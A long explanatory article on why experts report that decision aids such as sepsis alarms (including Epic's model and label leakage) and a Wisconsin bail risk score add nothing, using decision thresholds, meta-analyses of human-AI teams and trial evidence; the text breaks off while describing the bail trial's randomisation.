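# Why expert users often report that AI decision aids add nothing

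## What a decision aid can add, and five reasons it may seem to add nothing

A decision aid is a tool that gives a person a prediction, score, alert or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use programs that estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, courts give judges scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and companies give their planners statistical forecasts of demand. Some of these tools use machine learning, while others only add up a few numbers.

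Experts who receive such output often report that it adds nothing. EWS 2.0, an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), did well in validation. Its positive likelihood ratio was 13, meaning that an alert raised the estimated odds of severe sepsis 13-fold. *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System* describes a survey of nurses and doctors who had worked with the alarm for five months. Most said that an alert had not changed their view of the patient's risk. Judges who received a risk score at sentencing have made a similar complaint.

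"It adds nothing" can mean that the expert learned nothing, that her decision stayed the same, or that the outcome was no better for the patient or defendant. Any of these can be true while the others are false. A doctor who finds out that a patient's risk is 60% rather than 40% has learned something, but if she would treat at either figure, her decision stays the same. A ward that requires a blood test after every alarm will order more tests even if nobody learns anything from the alarms. And a doctor may treat a patient earlier because of an alert, but the patient may still die. A questionnaire measures only what experts believe they learned. Finding out whether decisions changed requires comparing decisions with and without the aid, and finding out whether anyone was better off requires following the outcomes.

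### Information, thresholds and value

Let H stand for what the expert knows, A for the aid's output and Y for the outcome. The aid carries incremental signal, meaning information about Y beyond H, only if P(Y | H, A) differs from P(Y | H) in some cases. We can't determine whether it does from how well the aid predicts Y by itself.

An aid that adds incremental signal is useful only if it sometimes moves the expert's probability across a decision threshold, the probability above which she would act differently. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out this threshold for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Suppose that treating an ill patient brings a benefit B and treating a healthy one does a harm C. Treatment is then the better choice when the probability of illness exceeds C / (B + C). This threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 25% if it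 is three times the harm. Now suppose an abnormal test result puts the probability of disease at 98% and a normal result puts it at 76%. The test is informative, but a doctor whose threshold is 50% will treat the patient after either result.

The value of the aid combines both conditions. Write u*(H) for the expected utility of the best action given H, and u*(H, A) for the expected utility of the best action given H and A together. The value of the aid to this expert is the average difference:

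V(A | H) = E[u*(H, A)] − E[u*(H)]

For someone who updates correctly, this quantity cannot be negative. Having seen A, she can still do whatever she would have done without it, so her best choice with A is on average at least as good as her best choice without it, and strictly better if A might change what she does. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The proof assumes that the evidence is free. It also assumes that the person knows how reliable the evidence is and how it relates to what she already knew, which is a strong assumption for a real decision aid.

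### A thousand patients

Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. A doctor examines all of them and suspects 150, of whom 70 are ill. So a patient she suspects has a 47% chance of being ill, and a patient she does not suspect has a 3.5% chance, because 30 of the other 850 are ill.

Aid 1 flags the same 150 patients as the doctor. It is as accurate as she is, but it has no incremental signal for her because its flags don't change any of the probabilities.

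Aid 2 is equally accurate and also catches 70% of the ill and wrongly flags about 9% of the healthy, but its errors are independent of hers. Among the patients she did not suspect, it flags about 21 of the 30 who are ill and about 73 who are healthy. A patient she had thought well therefore has about a 22% risk of being ill if Aid 2 flags them. If she acts at 10%, the alarm changes the patient's care. If she acts at 25%, it does not, and she will find that Aid 2 interrupts her 94 times without giving her a reason to act.

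Aid 2 is also informative when it gives no alarm. It doesn't flag about 94 of the patients the doctor does suspect, and their risk falls from 47% to about 22%. A doctor with a threshold of 25% ought to stop treating them, but the gain is small. If one needless treatment counts as one unit of harm, she avoids 73 units by sparing healthy patients and gives up three units of benefit for each of 21 ill ones, a net gain of 10. By the same arithmetic, a doctor with a threshold of 10% gains 116 units by acting on the new alarms. Few doctors would call off a treatment because an alarm didn't sound, especially if the hospital presents the aid purely as an alarm.

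Aid 1 and Aid 2 would look identical in a table of accuracy figures. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that the ratio between an aid's value to a given expert and its value when used alone can be any size from zero upward. Their example of a low ratio is an AI that reads the same X-ray as the radiologist. Their example of a high ratio involves a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases, raise false alarms on 1% of healthy people, and draw on different evidence. Taken alone, a positive flag from either means a 6.5% chance of disease, which is too low to justify a risky treatment. Flags from both raise the chance to 83.1%, which could justify it.

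Their model also includes a measure of overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If developers improve an AI by letting it draw more cues from the same pool, this share stays roughly constant, so a domain with high overlap will still have it after several generations of better models. New sensors or new kinds of data would change the share. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, likewise find that the correlation between human and AI errors is a key factor. When the errors are negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the human, decision makers can use strategies that guarantee an improvement even if they don't know exactly how good each source is.

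### Five explanations for the complaint

In practice nobody combines information perfectly. Amin and colleagues show that, for common measures of error such as squared error, an expert's actual gain from an aid equals the aid's value under perfect use minus a penalty for misuse. The penalty can exceed the value, in which case the expert would have done better without the aid. The complaint that an aid adds nothing can therefore come from the information itself, whether and how it reaches the decision, how the expert handles it, or how the result was measured.

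**No incremental signal.** The expert is right that the aid adds nothing, as she would be about Aid 1. Researchers can test this without anyone using the aid. They record the expert's judgment before she sees the output, wait for the outcomes, and check whether the output still predicts them among cases she judged alike. Among the 850 patients the doctor did not suspect, 22% of those Aid 2 flagged would turn out to be ill, compared with about 1% of the rest. Aid 1 would flag none of the 850. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) develops a measure of this kind and applies it to several image-recognition models. Each model captured at least 20% of the total available information value that the human decisions had not used, and the human decisions also held information that the models lacked. Such tests can overstate what an aid adds,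 because a recorded decision leaves out some of what the expert knows. A doctor who writes "not suspected" may still have been more worried about some patients than others. Asking her for a probability reduces this problem.

**Poor integration.** The aid's output is informative, but it arrives too late, in the wrong place, or to the wrong person, or it concerns a choice nobody is making. Time stamps reveal much of this. For example, if clinicians regularly order antibiotics before the alert, the alert cannot have prompted those orders. Researchers can also run an experiment in which they send the same output earlier, or to another member of staff, and see whether decisions change. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of what healthcare professionals think of their tools, reports that they valued predictions when the data at hand were diffuse, the right course was hard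 to foresee, and the alert came with a specific intervention.

**Distrust.** The expert understands the output but gives it too little weight because of its source. The professionals in the same review complained of frequent false alarms, low precision and opaque algorithms. Not all of that is distrust in this sense, since experts are right to give an imprecise alarm little weight. To isolate distrust, researchers can show experts the same estimate with the same track record, telling some that it comes from a colleague and others that it comes from a computer. If the second group gives it less weight, they are discounting it because of its source. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, an interview study, lists workflow, trust and relevance at the bedside as separate obstacles. A hospital that tries to solve an integration problem by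 building trust will probably waste its effort.

**Faulty combination.** The expert uses the output but combines it wrongly with her own judgment. Suppose the docter treats Aid 1 as an independent second opinion, although it gives her no information. When it agrees with her about a patient she suspects, she raises her estimate from 47% to 87%, though the true figure is still 47%. If she would operate only above 60%, she now operates on 150 people, 80 of whom are healthy. Without the aid she would have operated on none of them, so the aid has made her decisions worse.

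Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, call this error "signal dependence neglect" and distinguish it from "automation neglect", which means giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own information. To detect either, researchers need the expert's probabilities with and without the aid on the same cases, and a benchmark for correctly combining the expert's information with the AI's. The distinction also helps separate faulty combination from distrust. In their model, an expert who only underweights the AI still gains something from it, so if experts do worse with the aid than without it, underweighting cannot be the only cause.

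**Measurement failure.** The aid has an effect, good or bad, but the report or statistic used to judge it does not show it. A doctor who acts on every new alarm from Aid 2 treats 21 ill patients she would have missed, but she also meets 73 false alarms. When asked for her impression, she may well remember the false alarms. Mortality figures could miss the benefit too. If treatment saves one ill patient in ten, the aid prevents about two deaths per thousand patients, which a small trial would not detect. Averages also hide effects when an aid improves some decisions and spoils as many others. The remedy is to randomise access to the aid, record decisions and outcomes separately from opinions, and include enough cases. If users say on a questionnaire that the aid did not influence them, but their decisions differ from those of colleagues without it, the questionnaire failed to measure the aid's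 influence.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A doctor who repeatedly receives an alert late may learn to ignore it and keep ignoring it even after someone fixes the timing.

### Better than the expert, or better than both

Studies of human–AI teams use two standards of success, and summaries of these studies often confuse them. The first is the gain over the human alone, which is how much better an expert does with the AI than without it. The second, complementarity, is stricter because the assisted expert must do better than both the expert alone and the AI alone.

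*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. The combination of human and AI did better than the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone by 0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to that meta-analysis, covers many more studies, including work on generative AI, and found the same pattern. The combination beat the human alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes, and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35 across the 171 that allowed the comparison.

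Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from a single experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The aid helped them a great deal, but they would have scored higher by copying its answers. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Across the whole meta-analysis, combinations outperformed both the human and the AI alone where the human was stronger, but not where the AI was. The suggested reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

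So a finding of "no complementarity" often means that the expert improved with the aid but the AI alone would have done better still, which does not support her claim that the aid gave her nothing. Results also varied widely between studies. Participants ranged from doctors to students and online crowdworkers, although the type of participant made no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn from outcomes when the AI was right. Experiments that did provide this outcome feedback showed somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative.

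People may also do better with an AI than alone only because they adopt its answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) tests for this by separating problems the AI could solve alone from those it could not, and by checking whether people's final answers simply followed the AI's. The answers did not simply follow the AI's, so pure copying cannot explain the gain in that data.

### Formulas that went unused

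The dispute long predates machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a comparison of "clinical" prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in his head, with "statistical" prediction, which uses a formula or table. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his count of 16 to 20 relevant studies, on matters such as college grades, parole and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

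Four decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) reported on 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts did better in 8. The full meta-analysis, Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. The margin is modest and the many ties matter, but a formula that ties with an expert is usually cheaper.

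In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the data that went into the formula and more, and in none did the formula have more than the experts. An expert could truthfully have said that she already knew every input. The formula could still improve on her prediction, because people weight familiar facts poorly and inconsistently. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of Hodgkin's disease, then fatal, in which pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' nine ratings modestly predicted survival. Such a formula has no incremental signal for an ideal reasoner, since it is computed from what she already knows, but it can have a good deal for a real expert. An expert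 who says "it told me nothing new" can therefore be right that she knew all the facts, even though the forecast contained new information.

Some of the early studies also gave experts the formula's answer as a decision aid. In one that Meehl reviewed, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 college freshmen. Even when they knew the formula's prediction, they tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. But the poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they could use its predictions. The aid improved on the human alone without producing complementarity, as the meta-analyses found seventy years later. Dawes and colleagues report a similar result for baseball awards, where participants learned of a simple rule that picked the winner 70% of the time. Those who knew little about baseball did better than those who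 knew a lot, apparently because they used the rule more often.

None of this brought the formulas into general use. In 1996 Grove and Meehl wrote that most professionals still relied on their own judgment for such predictions. Their suggested reasons included fear for jobs, professional self-image, attachment to theories, dislike of being outdone by a computer and, most important in their view, poor scientific education. Both were committed advocates of the formulas, and these reasons were conjectures. They had measured how accurate the formulas were, but not why people used them so little.

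## Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. The first treatments, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, are easy to give, but sepsis is harder to recognise because fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure have many other causes. An alarm that gave a few hours' notice could save lives, provided the doctor had not already noticed the sepsis.

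A sepsis alarm is a program that runs on the electronic health record, the hospital's database of vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and orders. It recalculates a score for each patient as new data arrive, or every 15 to 20 minutes, and notifies staff when the score passes a limit. The simplest alarms count abnormal values. Machine-learning alarms use a model, fitted to the records of past patients with and without sepsis, to combine many values into one risk score. The hospital usually chooses the limit, and a lower limit catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

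### Two alarms in Philadelphia

In September 2012, the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals introduced a sepsis alarm based on six measurements: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white blood cell count, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If four were abnormal at once, the alarm paged the responsible provider (a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) and a rapid response coordinator, and showed a notice on the nurse's screen. All three had to evaluate the patient at the bedside within 30 minutes.

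A month after the launch, Guidi, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning and Response*, surveyed staff who had received alerts at one of the hospitals. The system sent 247 alerts over six weeks, and 127 providers (51%) and 105 nurses (43%) returned the questionnaire. A third of the providers found the alert helpful and 24% thought it had improved care, yet 39% said it had given them new information and 44% said they had changed the patient's management because of it. So at least one provider in nine reported changing a patient's care because of an alert but did not find it helpful. Nurses were somewhat more positive on every question.

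This gap has at least two possible explanations. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* (Chen, 2016) suggests that the alert might have improved care without clinicians giving it credit. The alert might also have led them to order tests for patients who did not need them. Respondents rated about 80% of the patients as stable both before and after the alert, and the changes they made were mostly closer monitoring, basic tests, fluids and antibiotics. A clinician who hurries to a stable patient's bedside and orders a blood test has changed the patient's care, but may reasonably feel that the alert wasted her time.

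The hospitals' order records help decide between these readings. Before the launch, the alarm ran for three months without notifying anyone, logging the patients it would have flagged. *Development, Implementation, and Impact of an Automated Early Warning and Response System* (Umscheid, Betesh and colleagues, 2015) compared those 595 patients with the 545 who set off the live alarm in the same months a year later. The share with an antibiotic order within three hours rose from 13% to 23%, and the share with a lactate test rose from 10% to 23%. The odds of an antibiotic order also doubled among patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis, so the extra orders were not all needless.

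After each alert, the coordinator also recorded what the team believed had caused it. Teams blamed sepsis for over a third of the alerts, and in more than 90% of those cases they said they had already known about it. Some of this may be hindsight, since few people like to report that they learned of sepsis from an alert. But if most of the teams were right, they learned nothing new about the diagnosis from the alarm, as experts often complain, and antibiotic orders still rose. The likely reason is the compulsory meeting. A doctor can suspect sepsis and still put off the antibiotics until the next blood result, but this is harder with a nurse and a coordinator at the bedside.

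Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the hospitals that year may have affected the results. Deaths also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance. The alarm seems to have changed decisions, but there is no firm evidence that patients lived longer. Looking only at the helpfulness ratings would have been a measurement failure, because a hospital would have missed a near doubling of antibiotic orders.

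In 2016 the hospitals replaced the counting alarm with EWS 2.0, the machine-learning alarm mentioned at the start. In *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) describe how they trained 100 decision trees on 162,212 past hospital stays, using 587 features such as a patient's latest heart rate or its rate of change over 24 hours. They set the alert threshold to give about ten alerts a day across three hospitals. In validation, 29% of the patients the alarm flagged had severe sepsis or septic shock, and it caught 26% of all such cases. Staff again received a request to assess the patient at the bedside, but they did not have to carry out any particular intervention.

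Users liked the predictive alarm less than earlier users had liked the counting alarm. *Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2019) reports a survey from November and December 2016, with one questionnaire within six hours of an alert and another after 48 hours. For 362 alerts, 180 nurses (50%) and 107 providers (30%) responded. Of these, 42% of the nurses but only 16% of the providers found the alert helpful. Among the providers, 62% had not changed their view of the patient's risk, 13% had learned something new from the alert, and 9% had changed the patient's management. Because seven in ten providers did not respond, these percentages could be considerably too high or too low.

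In the survey's interim results, people who found the alert unhelpful complained that it went off for irrelevant findings and for abnormalities they already knew about. Those who found it helpful mentioned better communication within the team and more frequent monitoring. The share of providers who called it helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours. Some may have decided the alert was right as the illness developed. But only 30 providers completed the second questionnaire, compared with 83 for the first, and those who found the alert helpful may have been more likely to reply.

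An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 13 could leave most doctors unmoved because that figure compares flagged patients with hospital patients in general, many of whom are obviously not septic. The provider who gets the page has usually already seen her patient's fever and falling blood pressure, and such signs contributed most to the score. She needs a way to tell septic patients from others who look equally ill, and the alarm may be much worse at that.

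The order records for EWS 2.0 agree fairly well with the survey. Giannini and colleagues compared a silent period with the months when alerts went out, and found slightly more lactate tests and intravenous fluids but no significant change in antibiotics or deaths. However, among the 73% of flagged patients for whom staff had not yet placed at least two of the usual orders for suspected sepsis, those who went to intensive care got there sooner, after a median of 8 hours instead of 24. This is one result among many comparisons, but it suggests that staff did learn something from the alarm about a few patients. Four years with the older alarm may also have already improved the care of the rest, leaving EWS 2.0 less to add.

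### The Epic Sepsis Model and label leakage

The "no incremental signal" explanation is easiest to test on the sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, whose medical record software runs in more than half of American hospitals. Epic released the first version of the alarm's model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC (the chance that the model ranks a random septic patient above a random non-septic one) of 0.76 to 0.83.

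*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, although it generated alerts for 18% of all patients. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught. The model therefore flagged 38 patients for each one whose sepsis it caught and whose antibiotics were late. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies of this version, covering more than 900,000 patients or stays, and found a similar AUROC of 0.65.

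Much of the difference from Epic's figures comes from timing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. By his account, the model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians caught, at the time they caught them. The Michigan team excluded scores from after the clinician intervened.

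Suppose a doctor finds a patient feverish and confused at 2:00 p.m. She suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, a blood culture and antibiotics, which appear in the record within minutes. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, and in past records patients on antibiotics had sepsis far more often than others did. The patient's score therefore jumps, and an alert appears at 2:20. At 6:00 the last laboratory result comes back and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before 6:00 will credit the model with predicting sepsis more than three and a half hours ahead, but the doctor learned nothing new from the alert because she was already treating the patient for sepsis.

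Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer, in this case the doctor's own suspicion, gets into the model's inputs. Leakage makes a model look accurate in a validation study but useless on the ward, and an accuracy figure for the whole stay cannot show the difference.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from this source. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, gave each patient the model's highest score before a cut-off time, and then moved the cut-off earlier. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

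| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Share of septic patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model's AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, which they tend to do when they strongly suspect sepsis. For predictions made before any of the four orders, the model did no better than guessing.

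Leakage explains only part of the decline, because an earlier cut-off also leaves a model with less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded predictions made after the first order. The Epic model's performance fell by 0.15 over the same interval, so perhaps three-fifths of its decline would have happened even without information from the doctors' orders. Whatever the reason for the decline, the score does not help a doctor who has not yet ordered anything.

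This comes close to the previous section's test for incremental signal, using the orders as a proxy for the doctor's suspicion. The proxy is imperfect because some lactate tests are routine, and a doctor may worry for an hour before she orders anything. The study also covers only one hospital. Even so, a clinician there who said she learned nothing from the alarm would have been right about most of its correct alerts.

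### Predicting the wrong moment

Removing the orders from a model's inputs would not solve the problem if the model predicts an event that comes too late. Many developers train their models on Sepsis-3, a consensus definition under which sepsis begins when signs of infection and organ failure coincide. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres vignettes of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 onset four hours ahead would therefore still alert these clinicians, on average, three hours after they wanted to begin treatment.

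Clinicians on a ward are probably slower than that, because someone answering a questionnaire about sepsis is already thinking of sepsis and has no other patients waiting. In the Michigan records, where the researchers used a different definition, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. The seven-hour gap is better evidence of what doctors think they should do than of how they behave, and an alarm might still help them do what they think they should.

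### Alert fatigue

When most alarms need no action, staff stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue. About 12% of the patients Epic's first model flagged at Michigan had sepsis, so staff who looked at each flagged patient only once would have examined eight to find one case. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

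These sepsis alerts deserved little weight, so clinicians had good reason to dismiss them, even if doing so looked like distrust. Training sessions on the value of AI would not have made the alerts more informative. However, clinicians can keep dismissing alerts out of habit after a hospital installs a better model behind the same pop-up window. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but leaves each remaining alert as unreliable as before.

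### TREWS and the problem of prompt responders

The most favourable large studies of the period are of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Johns Hopkins researchers developed it and ran it in five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington. A provider who receives an alert can open a page in the patient's record, see the tool's analysis, and enter whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

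*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers 469,419 patient encounters over two years. TREWS, a sepsis alert system, flagged 6.7% of them, including 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases. Providers evaluated 89% of the alerts, most of them within three hours, and agreed in 38% of those evaluations that the patient had sepsis. In earlier studies, clinicians had typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. The system's accuracy and its placement inside software that staff already used probably helped raise the response rate. Responses still depended on workload, and providers were less likely to evaluate an alert after 24 hours with many alerts.

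Providers can evaluate an alert without learning anything from it, so the effects on care matter more. The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when providers confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. A companion study, summarised in Physician's Weekly, looked at 6,877 septic patients whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% lower in relative terms, among patients whose provider confirmed the alert within three hours.

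Both results compare patients who all had the alarm but whose providers responded differently, and providers do not respond at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which may answer the alert late and also do everything else late. Henry and colleagues found that providers were more likely to dismiss alerts about septic patients when the patients lacked the key symptoms, when they were severely ill in other ways, or during evening and night shifts. Patients like these might well do worse with or without an alarm.

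An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the alarm has no effect. Of 200 septic patients, half have a typical illness and a 10% risk of death, and half have a confusing one and a 20% risk. Providers promptly confirm the alarm for 80 of the typical patients and 40 of the confusing ones. Of these 120 patients, 16 die (13%). Of the other 80, 14 die (17.5%). The alarm therefore appears to have reduced mortality by about four percentage points.

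The TREWS researchers knew this and adjusted for the differences they could measure, so their estimate is much better than the raw comparison in the example. But they could not adjust for what the record leaves out, most importantly what the provider already suspected. A doctor who is already worried about sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics at once, and she might have ordered them just as fast without the alert. This objection applies especially to the antibiotic result. The Epic model raised a similar difficulty, but here the doctor's suspicion would inflate the alarm's apparent benefit rather than its apparent accuracy.

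TREWS shows that poor response rates are not inevitable. Finding out how many lives it saved, if any, would require comparing patients whose doctors received alerts with similar patients whose doctors did not.

### Newer models and randomised trials

The results so far concern models that hospitals ran between 2012 and 2020. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, according to the company, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

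Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. Like Kamran and colleagues, they also ran a test that counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC was only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases that the model caught, its score passed the alert threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site. A clinician's claim that the model only repeats her own suspicion is therefore less well supported for the new version than for the old one.

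These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The alerts were live during the study, so an alert could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers counted as evidence of sepsis. Their definition also left out septic patients whom nobody treated, who are the ones who most need an alarm. The analysis excluded between 10% and 30% of septic patients because they met the criteria within an hour of arrival, when no blood count was available and the model's scores are unreliable.

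The new model also produces many false alarms. If it were set to catch 60% of cases, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A patient who triggers an alert therefore has a roughly 3% to 5% risk of developing sepsis in that period. A doctor who would start antibiotics at a 10% risk has no reason to start them because of such an alert, though it might justify another set of vital signs. Doctors may well keep complaining that the alerts add nothing, but for a different reason than before. The alerts now contain information, but seldom enough to change a decision about treatment.

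*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examined whether patients did better with Epic's model in one health system, which the validation had not done. In the first four months after clinicians could see the scores, 1.21% of inpatients died, against 1.82% expected from earlier data, and fewer patients than expected received antibiotics. A sepsis alarm could plausibly prevent far fewer than a third of all inpatient deaths, because many inpatients die of something else. The comparison was not randomised, and sepsis was less common in those months, so differences between the patients probably explain part of the drop.

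Randomised trials avoid this problem and that of the prompt responders because they count every patient assigned to the alarm, including those whose doctors ignored it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two such trials in emergency departments. One assigned 598 patients with sepsis to standard care or to care with a warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. With the flag and message, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and patients had a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, compared with 22.5. The other trial analysed 574 patients in a Thai hospital. With a machine-learning alert, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it, although the median time was only four minutes shorter.

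These trials are the best evidence that a sepsis alarm can change what doctors do, but they are weaker evidence of why. In the first, much of the effect may have come from the pharmacist's message, which brought in a second person who could speed up delivery of the drugs. The compulsory bedside meeting may have played a similar role in Philadelphia. A trial that sent the pharmacist a message for every patient with suspected sepsis, with and without a risk score, could separate the effect of the message from that of the score. Evidence on outcomes is still uncommon. Of the 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), only three looked at what happened to patients once the alarm was in use.

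## A randomised trial of a bail risk score in Wisconsin

Most of the sepsis studies could not separate the effect of a score from the effect of what came with it, such as a compulsory meeting or a message to a pharmacist. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment that came closer to doing so. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, the official setting bail received a risk score in about half of the cases, chosen in effect at random, and decided the rest without it. Researchers then recorded the decisions and what the arrested people did afterwards. The official who decided most of the cases thought highly of the score, so the usual complaint was absent. The trial found that the score changed some of his decisions, but did not find that it made them more accurate.

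### The hearing and the score

After an arrest, an American court must decide whether the person goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. In Dane County, a commissioner, a judicial officer who handles the early stages of cases, decides this at a first appearance hearing, usually within about two days. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on the trial, the commissioner sits in a courtroom attached to the jail and sees 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, for three to seven minutes each. He reads the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and a prosecutor and a public defender can each speak.

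He then chooses between two kinds of bond. With a signature bond, the arrestee promises to return to court and pays nothing up front. With cash bail, the arrestee stays in jail until he deposits a set sum. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry, so an arrestee who can't raise the money may stay in jail until the case is over. State law limits the amount to what is necessary to bring the arrestee back to court, and commissioners think mainly about whether he will turn up for the next hearing.

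The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a points system that estimates how people will behave if the court releases them. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists its nine inputs:

- age at arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was already pending
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier violent convictions
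- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

Race and gender are not among the inputs. According to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), each input carries points that reflect how strongly it is related to the outcome. The points produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A pending charge counts towards all three, while some inputs count towards only one.

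The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each county writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation, based on its laws, policies and resources. Dane County's rules led to one of four recommendations, from a signature bond to cash bail of more than $2,500, and could add a level of supervision. The commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal record they were based on, and could ignore any of it.

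### How the trial worked

A clerk numbered each case as it entered the system. If the number was even, court staff printed the PSA report for the commissioner and both lawyers; if it was odd, the software blocked printing. Nobody at the hearing could choose the number, and mistakes were easy to spot because everyone could see it.

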